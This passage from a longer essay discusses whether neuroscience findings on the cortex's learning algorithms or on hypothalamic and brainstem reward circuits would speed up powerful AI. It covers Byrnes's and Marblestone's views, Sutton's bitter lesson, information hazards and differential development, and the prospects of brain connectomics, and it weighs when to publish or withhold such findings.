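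A flaw in this simple version is that a screen of random static stays unpredictable, so it could keep giving a reward of 0.4 forever. Byrnes worries about a related problem, that an AI with undirected curiosity might spend its time finding ever deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds and learn nothing about people or technology. Human newborns seem to have some protection against this, because their brainstems direct their attention to faces and speech.

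Byrnes thinks an AI would need such drives mainly at the start, before it has learned that looking for new information is useful. Once it knows a fair amount and is trying to invent a better solar cell, for example, it will look for new information because doing so has helped before.

Machine learning already has curiosity bonuses, so discovering that people are curious wouldn't add much. But if a neuroscientist worked out how a baby's brain picks things that are new, learnable and worth learning about, that could well help make AI more capable.

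Differences in what people find interesting might explain some differences in ability. The same reader asked Byrnes how genes could make someone good at maths if the cortex is uniform. Byrnes replied that genes might change the learning algorithm's settings or the wiring between areas, or they might make a person want to think about maths. His five-year-old, for example, would interrupt dinner to announce that 9 × 9 is 81. Ten extra minutes of maths a day adds up to about 61 hours of practice a year.

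### The bitter lesson

Byrnes and Marblestone both think AI researchers have something important to learn from the brain. The best-known reason to doubt this comes from Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, and that these programs benefit for a while until general methods with more computing power overtake them.

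The chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go programs succeeded the same way 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did far more computation.

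Suppose a built-in trick improves a program as much as ten times the computing power would, and the same money buys twice as much computing power every two years. A program without the trick will then match today's program with it in under seven years. The program with the trick gets faster computers too, so it stays ahead if the trick still helps at larger scales. Sutton claims that such tricks usually stop helping and can even get in the way.

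The essay recommends building in only methods that can discover what minds contain, chiefly search and learning, and not the contents themselves, such as ideas about space or objects. If the cortex has a better learning algorithm than machine learning does, that algorithm would be such a method, so the essay doesn't count against Byrnes. It is less favourable to Marblestone, because a thousand special-purpose rewards look a lot like built-in knowledge. The same goes for a vision project Marblestone describes, based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's work, which builds in assumptions about objects' surfaces and how objects block one another from view.

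According to Asterisk, many AI researchers had concluded by around 2020 that hand-crafted details weren't worth the trouble, whether or not they came from the brain. The transformer, the architecture behind large language models, owes little to neuroscience. But Sutton doesn't think bigger language models will be enough. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, he thinks they can't learn on the job and that AI will need a new architecture to do so. He and Byrnes therefore agree on one of the main things AI lacks.

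### What AI has taken from neuroscience

The algorithms in the two most famous examples of brain-inspired AI did not come from neuroscientists. Sutton published temporal-difference learning in 1988, drawing on psychologists' theories of how animals learn, and Schultz and colleagues matched it to dopamine signals in 1997. The computer scientist Long-Ji Lin described experience replay, in which a program stores its experiences and trains on them again, in 1992. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known evidence of replay in sleeping rats in 1994.

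Neuroscience may still have encouraged the use of both ideas. DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing program combined them, and Asterisk describes the program as partly an echo of dopamine learning and hippocampal replay. Marblestone, who used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team, thinks the dopamine evidence was part of why the company used temporal-difference learning.

If he is right, a finding can speed up AI even when machine learning already has the algorithm, because engineers can use the finding to decide which of their many methods is worth years of effort. The three conditions don't cover this kind of help. It is also very hard to measure, since nobody can find out what DeepMind would have built without Schultz's monkey recordings.

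The best example of direct transfer from neuroscience to AI is in vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle in a particular place. In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network that similarly repeated the same small detectors across the whole picture. His design led to *convolutional networks*, one of which won the field's main image-recognition contest in 2012. Even Sutton lists convolution among the few things that modern vision systems still build in.

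Hubel and Wiesel's discovery took half a century to transfer to machine vision, largely because engineers lacked the computing power and labelled pictures to make such networks work well. A finding that looks useless to AI today might likewise become useful once something else improves.

None of these cases involves an innate reward. This fits equally well with Marblestone's complaint that researchers have neglected rewards and Byrnes's view that learning algorithms matter more for capability. More recently, neuroscientists have often borrowed ideas from AI, as when Dabney and colleagues used an AI method to explain the differences between dopamine neurons.

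Newer examples of brain findings that improved AI are more modest. Marblestone mentions that some years ago his friend Joel Dapello passed images through a model of the primary visual cortex before giving them to a convolutional network, and got better results in some respects. That model describes how the visual cortex represents images, not how it learns, so findings about representation can sometimes be useful too. Mineault and colleagues report that methods inspired by the brain can make networks harder to fool with altered inputs. They count this as a gain in safety, but it can also make AI more capable, since a self-driving car that is harder to fool drives better.

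The project based on Tsao's work aims for a larger gain, a vision system that needs less training. It had just begun when Marblestone described it in December 2025. The result would be convincing if the system beat an otherwise identical one with the same data and computing power, and kept its lead when both got ten times as much.

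## Which findings to publish or speed up

A neuroscientist who works out how the cortex keeps learning for decades would have a reason to delay publishing if the result might let someone build a much more capable AI before anyone knew how to control it. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an *information hazard* as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. People commonly presume that spreading knowledge is good, and Bostrom thinks they easily overlook these hazards because they are often subtler than physical threats.

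*Types of information hazards* lists several of Bostrom's categories. A *data hazard* is information whose details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An *idea hazard* is a general idea that creates a risk even without the details. An *attention hazard* comes from pointing people to something already public. In neuroscience, a brain map would be data, the principle behind a learning rule would be an idea, and announcing that a forgotten paper from 1998 held the key to powerful AI would be drawing attention.

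*Differential technology development* means trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive by slowing dangerous ones and speeding up protective ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the example of delaying advanced AI and synthetic biology while investing in AI safety and biosafety, and warns that the necessary coordination may be hard. A funder can also influence the order by choosing which part of the brain to study, even if every result is public.

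### What Byrnes publishes and what he keeps back

In 2020, the reader who asked Byrnes about cortical uniformity also admitted feeling slightly nervous whenever he published a new post, because it might bring powerful AI closer. The reader asked whether he had considered leaving some of his research unpublished.

Byrnes replied that he had ideas about the details of the cortical algorithm that he hadn't seen in the literature. He didn't plan to post them or particularly want to pursue them. In another exchange around that time, he said he had opinions about what the neurons in layer 2 of the cortex calculate, but wouldn't blog about them on the off chance that he was right.

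He had also sent one post to a couple of people before publishing it, and neither saw a problem. He said he would be glad if someone set up a review board to give second opinions on his riskier posts. The subject made him uncomfortable because it seemed arrogant to think that blog posts he wrote in his free time could advance the field.

He does publish the large-scale framework, which people need in order to work out what could go wrong with a brain-like AI. He thought big-picture writing was more likely to do good than harm, with one exception. If everyone came to believe that a certain path would soon lead to powerful AI, teams around the world might race along it and neglect safety.

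The line between the framework and its details is hard to draw exactly. Byrnes's series explains how a predictor in the striatum could learn from brainstem signals, in enough detail for a programmer to try it. The predictors are also useful to safety researchers because they are central to his account of how innate reactions become attached to learned ideas. He seems to withhold mainly how the cortex builds its world model.

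### Hypothalamus first, cortex later

Byrnes gave a fuller argument in his 2023 post on connectomics. If people understand the cortex first, they will have an algorithm that can run a powerful AI, and perhaps a wish to make it compassionate, but they won't know how. If they understand the hypothalamus and brainstem first, they will know something about how to produce compassion before they have a powerful AI to give it to. The argument has four premises:

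1. The cortex's learning algorithms could lead to very powerful AI.
2. The circuits that produce rewards would add little to an AI's capability, and understanding them would help to make it safe.
3. If powerful AI arrives later, people will have more time for safety research.
4. People can influence which discovery comes first.

If all four are true, researchers should try to explain the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex. Byrnes would ideally like a very long gap between the two.

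Byrnes thinks neuroscientists are doing the opposite. By his estimate, almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Their interest in the brainstem is mainly in the few places that send teaching signals to those regions, such as the midbrain dopamine neurons. They study how a reward changes what the brain has learned, whereas Byrnes most wants to know how the brain calculates the reward. He also thinks the cortex is the easier problem, since he considers it fairly uniform, while the hypothalamus has many unrelated circuits. Even with equal effort on both, researchers would probably understand the cortex first.

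This is the impression of someone who reads many neuroscience papers, not a count of researchers. But it fits the experiments on reward learning, many of which use food or juice as the reward and then track the dopamine response.

### Would the cortex's algorithm lead to powerful AI?

The first premise can be true without anyone building a complete artificial brain. If engineers could add the cortex's method of lifelong learning to a language model, discovering that method might speed up AI within a year or two.

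Language models might also lead to powerful AI without help from neuroscience. Byrnes doesn't expect this, but if he is wrong, withholding findings on the cortex will not have delayed powerful AI, and patients may have waited longer for treatments. In 2023 he recognised that another kind of AI might be developed first if people took longer to understand the cortex, but he didn't think this was a strong reason to speed up or slow down that work.

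Automated research would also weaken the case for secrecy, because an AI system that could do neuroscience might work out an unpublished algorithm from published recordings and brain maps. The same system could help to explain the hypothalamus, but it might make faster progress on the cortex. It can test a proposed learning algorithm on a computer in an afternoon, whereas finding out whether a circuit makes animals care for their young requires experiments on animals.

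### Would reward circuits only make AI safer?

The main objection to the second premise is that innate rewards may be a large part of why brains learn so efficiently, as Marblestone suspects. If he is right, a discovery about the hypothalamus could also bring powerful AI closer.

A discovery that speeds up AI capability might still be worth publishing. Suppose powerful AI is ten years away and safety researchers need fifteen years to prepare for it. A discovery about social rewards saves them 18 months and brings powerful AI forward by six months. The gap shrinks from five years to four, so the discovery helps. If it brought powerful AI forward by two years instead, the gap would grow to five and a half. The argument for publishing therefore requires only that research on reward circuits helps safety more than capability, which is easier to defend than the claim that it doesn't help capability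 at all.

The safety benefit is uncertain as well. Mineault and colleagues point out that humans wage war and favour people like themselves, so a straightforward copy of the human brain would have those faults. They recommend copying only helpful properties, such as the capacity to cooperate. Doing that with rewards would require knowing which circuit produces which motive. Developers would also have to choose to include the kinder motives, and an AI could still learn something unintended from the rewards.

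Byrnes gave two answers to a reader who doubted that the brain's steering parts succeed in steering the cortex. His cautious answer was that however these parts work, they could be useful tools, so people might as well understand them. His bolder answer was that they might solve the problem by making an AI care about people for the same reasons that people do. The cautious answer is enough to justify more research on the hypothalamus, but slowing down research on the cortex would require something closer to the bolder one.

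### Is later better?

*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) supports the third premise with an economic model. In the model, a harmful technology can become safe over time, but this happens more slowly if people already use it on a large scale. Waiting gives people time to learn whether the technology is harmful and to prepare for any harm. According to the paper, the idea of delaying to gain time is widespread among leading AI companies. A year's delay achieves much less, though, if nobody uses the time to work on the problem.

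Delaying AI for too long could be harmful. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* distinguishes *step risk*, the danger of a transition such as building the first superintelligent AI, from *state risk*, which builds up while the world stays vulnerable. While the world waits for AI, someone might also develop another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

Suppose the first year of delay lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and each further year lowers it by half as much as the one before. Suppose also that each year of delay adds 0.1 points of risk from other dangers. The first four years lower the AI risk by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 points, so each is worthwhile. The fifth lowers it by only about 0.06 points, so it does more harm than good. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning holds as long as safety research has diminishing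 returns.

Byrnes considered other ways the world might change during a delay. Chips will probably get cheaper, competition between countries could get better or worse, and every year brings some chance of an engineered plague. He thought all of these mattered less than the extra time for safety research.

### Can anyone change the order?

The mathematician John von Neumann would have doubted the fourth premise. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, in which he argued that the sciences are too intertwined for people to stop only the dangerous parts. He wrote that attempts to keep military science separate from open science succeed for "perhaps half a decade".

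Brain research is certainly intertwined, because the cortex, striatum and dopamine neurons form loops, and a study of how one of them learns usually reveals something about the others. But five years of secrecy could still be well worth having, and is slightly longer than the ideal delay in the example above. The bigger problem is that von Neumann was describing governments with classified laboratories, while a neuroscientist who keeps quiet can't stop another laboratory from making the same discovery.

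Most individual researchers can't delay progress much by keeping quiet. If 1,000 people would take ten years to find the cortex's algorithm, one more person of average ability would shorten the search by about four days. In 2020, Byrnes described his own contribution to that project as "epsilon", meaning tiny, compared with that of people who had worked on it full time for decades. He hoped he was contributing more than that to safety.

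An average can be misleading if a few ideas account for most of the progress. People who argue about scientific secrecy often compare two Bell Labs inventions, the transistor and Claude Shannon's theory of information. Several groups were close to inventing the transistor, so its inventors probably didn't bring it forward by much. Shannon's theory seems to have surprised almost everyone. But people disagree about how far ahead he was, because he was one of the first people to work with computers, and others might soon have needed the same ideas and found them.

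Credit assignment in the cortex looks more like the transistor, since many laboratories already know the problem is important and are working on it. Keeping the first solution secret might delay others by only months. An idea that answers a question nobody else has asked could stay undiscovered for much longer if its author kept it secret, though the author may find it hard to tell whether it matters.

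Speeding up research on the hypothalamus is much easier than slowing down research on the cortex. One funder can fund more work without anyone's permission, but a slowdown would need thousands of laboratories to agree. In one case Byrnes mentions, money and medical interest have already led researchers to map the hypothalamic circuits for hunger in detail, because those circuits are relevant to obesity. The fourth premise is therefore believable for the part of the plan that speeds up research, but doubtful for the part that slows it down.

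### The case for brain maps

Byrnes strongly favours connectomics. A map of the cortex mostly records what the cortex has learned, but a map of the hypothalamus and brainstem shows innate circuits, perhaps hundreds of them, that each do a particular job in a particular way. Much of what researchers need to know about those circuits is how they are wired. Byrnes says he would happily trade 20 papers based on brain scans for one that traces the connections of neurons.

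Mapping all these circuits is laborious, and few researchers bother unless a circuit matters for a well-known disease. Cheap wiring maps would change that. Byrnes would prefer maps of human brains, because he suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. He also wants to know which neurons release neuropeptides and which respond to them, since a wiring map doesn't show these small chemical messengers. Even with this information, researchers would have to interpret the circuits and test them with further experiments.

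His other reason is *whole-brain emulation*, the simulation of a particular person's brain on a computer. If it worked, the emulation should behave like the person, so people would know roughly what to expect. Byrnes had thought this desirable but unrealistic, because researchers would have to understand the brain's learning algorithms to emulate it, and somebody would use those algorithms to build a simpler brain-like AI first. If a complete map of a human brain already existed, emulation might arrive at nearly the same time as that AI. He still sees plenty of obstacles, since a map leaves out gene activity inside cells and chemicals that spread outside the synapses.

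Such a map is a long way off. In *A connectomics milestone* (3 September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced a complete wiring diagram of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. It has more neurons than any earlier brain map. A human brain has about 86 billion, roughly 500,000 times as many, and Januszewski and Jain say that modelling them is out of reach. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the team's next targets are two small fish, the larval zebrafish and the adult *Danionella*.

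The mouse is harder to judge. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) suggested that mapping a whole mouse brain might soon be feasible. The main expense is checking the results, because the software that traces neurons through the images makes many mistakes. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit that develops brain-mapping technology, estimated that correcting them by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion for one mouse. Its 2025 announcement of a new method describes a project that needed over a million manual corrections to trace about 1,500 mouse neurons, or more than 650 per neuron. At that rate, the mouse brain's roughly 70 million neurons would need over 45 billion corrections. The new method gives cells molecular barcodes, which should help software tell which fragments belong to the same neuron.

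In 2023, Byrnes had a "vague impression" that researchers might be able to map whole primate brains in the 2020s and human brains in the 2030s, if all went well. The first date now looks very optimistic, since Google's team is still planning to map only part of a mouse brain. If powerful AI arrives soon, human brain maps probably won't be ready in time to help.

There is also some evidence that a map of trained connections can help reveal the rule that trained them, which counts against Byrnes's reason for thinking that maps are safe to share. Januszewski and Jain helped map part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish, where a circuit resembling the cerebellum predicts sensory input. The researchers combined the map with other information to explain how the circuit learns. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

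A map of the cortex may reveal less, because the parts of a cerebellum-like circuit have unusually distinct jobs, and even there the researchers needed more than the map. But Byrnes's view isn't a consensus. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from the Cambridge laboratory that mapped the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, predicts that mouse and human connectomes will likely spur the development of brain-inspired AI. Byrnes could accept a small effect like this, since he expects maps to help much more with the innate circuits.

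### Arguments for silence and for openness

Some people in AI safety would go much further than Byrnes and stop publishing ideas and results about AI, including most safety research. They argue that almost any useful idea will help the people building powerful AI more than the people trying to make it safe, because the builders are far more numerous and have far more money. They worry even about ideas that are already public, because a public idea can go unnoticed for years until someone points it out. They would share research only in private with people they trust, though they admit that nobody has built a good system for this. They also accept that not publishing would make safety research harder, but they think the present situation is worse.

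Critics of sharing findings only within a trusted group reply that most scientific progress comes from large numbers of people building on one another's work. If later work had been shared only with the machine-learning experts of 2012, most of the people who have since improved the field couldn't have joined it. Nobody could have identified all of them in advance, just as no committee of physicists would have chosen Einstein when he was a patent clerk. The group would also have to judge everyone's ideas while developing its own, and capability researchers would keep sharing theirs.

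People who argue for silence are right that a result can do harm even if it helps safety researchers. But they give too much weight to how many researchers work on capabilities and how many on safety. A hundred capability researchers might read a paper for every safety researcher who does, and it would still be worth publishing if it saved the capability group a week and the safety group a year. Those two effects have to be estimated for each finding, and both supporters and opponents of publishing are guessing. A researcher who keeps an idea private also rarely finds out whether she was right to, so she can repeat the same mistake for years.

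Openness helps correct scientific errors. Demski could correct Byrnes's description of the value function because Byrnes had posted it. Other psychologists could discover how rarely rats take Tolman's shortcut because Tolman had described his experiment. Other people can't correct any errors in the ideas about the cortex that Byrnes has kept private.

The medical case is less speculative than the case about AI. NEPM's *UVM receives $19M grant to create a national neuroscience hub* (2026) quotes Richard Page, a medical school dean, who hopes that knowing how the brain's connections work will help people with multiple sclerosis or Parkinson's disease. SciTechDaily's *Researchers Map the Brain’s Mysterious “Blue Place” and Discover a Record-Breaking Neuron* describes a study of the locus coeruleus, a tiny brainstem region that releases norepinephrine. Common drugs for depression, anxiety and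 attention deficit hyperactivity disorder act on this chemical, and the region's neurons are among the first to degenerate in Alzheimer's disease. The researchers hope the study will eventually lead to drugs that act on some of the region's circuits and spare others.

Safety researchers need brain findings too. Byrnes wants to know how innate circuits produce kindness, and he relies on other people's published experiments to find out. If neuroscientists generally kept their findings secret, he would have much less to work with.

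### Five findings

The table applies these views to five discoveries. Advocates of openness would publish all five. The other columns apply the arguments to cases that nobody quoted here has judged in exactly this form, although Byrnes does favour brain maps and publishes essays like the last one listed.

| Finding | Byrnes's order of discovery | If innate rewards also make AI more capable | Stop publishing ideas about AI |
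|---|---|---|---|
| A synaptic learning rule in the cortex | Hold back if AI has nothing as good | Hold back if AI has nothing as good | Hold back |
| A whole-brain connectome | Speed up and publish | Weigh the risk in the reward circuits it shows | Probably hold back |
| A hypothalamic circuit for social bonding | Speed up and publish | Publish if it helps safety more | Hold back unless it clearly helps safety more |
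| A new account of dopamine | Depends on what it explains | Check both possible effects | Hold back if engineers could use it |
| A general essay on brain architecture | Publish without algorithmic details | Publish, with care about details of the rewards | Hold back |

The *synaptic learning rule* is the clearest case for caution, because engineers could try it at once. But if the rule turns out to be a biological approximation of backpropagation, which engineers already use, its discoverer could publish without much worry. She has a better reason to wait if the rule lets a network learn new facts for years without losing old ones. To find out, she could test it privately on a small network. A good result would be a reason for concern, but a poor one wouldn't prove the rule harmless, since some methods work only at a large scale.

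A laboratory could map and publish a whole-brain connectome in stages, beginning with the hypothalamus and brainstem and leaving the cortex until later. This would fit Byrnes's argument, and the first stage would cost far less than mapping the entire brain. But it would annoy the many neuroscientists who want the cortex, and an incomplete map would cut off the long connections between the two subsystems.

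Byrnes most hopes someone will find the *social bonding circuit*. Suppose researchers discover which signals make a mouse bond with a companion, and how its brain turns them into a reward. A safety researcher could use this as a starting point for an AI that cares about particular people. If the circuit also makes young animals pay attention to useful teachers, a robot company could use it to train robots faster. Publication could be worthwhile even if the company were interested only in that part, because safety researchers can't improve a social reward they know nothing about.

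A new account of dopamine could explain where a reward comes from, such as how the hypothalamus signals to dopamine neurons that an animal needs salt. It could instead explain the learning rule, such as why animals learn more from each reward when rewards are far apart, which could be more useful to engineers. Anatomical location isn't enough to distinguish the two kinds of finding. The study that SciTechDaily describes was of a brainstem region, but the neurons in its upper part send signals to the cortex and take part in learning. The researchers propose that norepinephrine and dopamine work together so that the brain can learn several complex concepts at once. Speeding up all brainstem research would therefore also speed up some research on learning.

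The *general essay* probably contains little that a determined engineer couldn't find elsewhere, so most of its risk is an attention hazard. An essay that explains why an AI needs carefully designed rewards could do a lot of good, but it might also persuade an investor to fund a company that builds brain-like AI and leaves the rewards for later. Byrnes evidently thinks the benefit is greater, which is a reasonable judgment for an author whose readers mostly care about safety.

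### What institutions do now

No journal, funder or laboratory appears to have adopted a rule for holding back brain findings that might make AI more capable. Major institutions are making more of their work available. The Allen Institute for Neural Dynamics says on its *Open Tools* page that it makes its data and tools available to everyone. E11 Bio put a brain-mapping dataset on Amazon's open data service in October 2025. Google's team made the male fly connectome available for anyone to explore and download.

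Public money is also going into wider access. The US National Science Foundation is spending $19 million over five years on an imaging observatory led by Davi Bock of the University of Vermont, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the female fly's brain map. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock now wants to make smaller maps for researchers who don't have the equipment. His pilot projects include single-celled organisms and the eyes of animals such as sharks.

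The closest thing to a policy is the roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, which encourages neuroscientists and funders to do more brain research for the sake of AI safety, including detailed brain simulations based on connectomes. They acknowledge that some ways of studying and copying the brain could increase the risks. They prefer work that doesn't drastically raise capability, which helps with choosing projects, but they give no procedure for deciding whether to publish a result that turns out to be dangerous.

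Marblestone, who co-wrote the roadmap, also wrote *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* with Andrew Payne of E11 Bio in August 2025. Marblestone and Byrnes disagree about how much innate rewards would add to an AI's capability, but both want more research on the circuits that produce those rewards. A funder who agreed could pay for maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and for the experiments needed to interpret them, without asking cortex researchers to withhold their findings.
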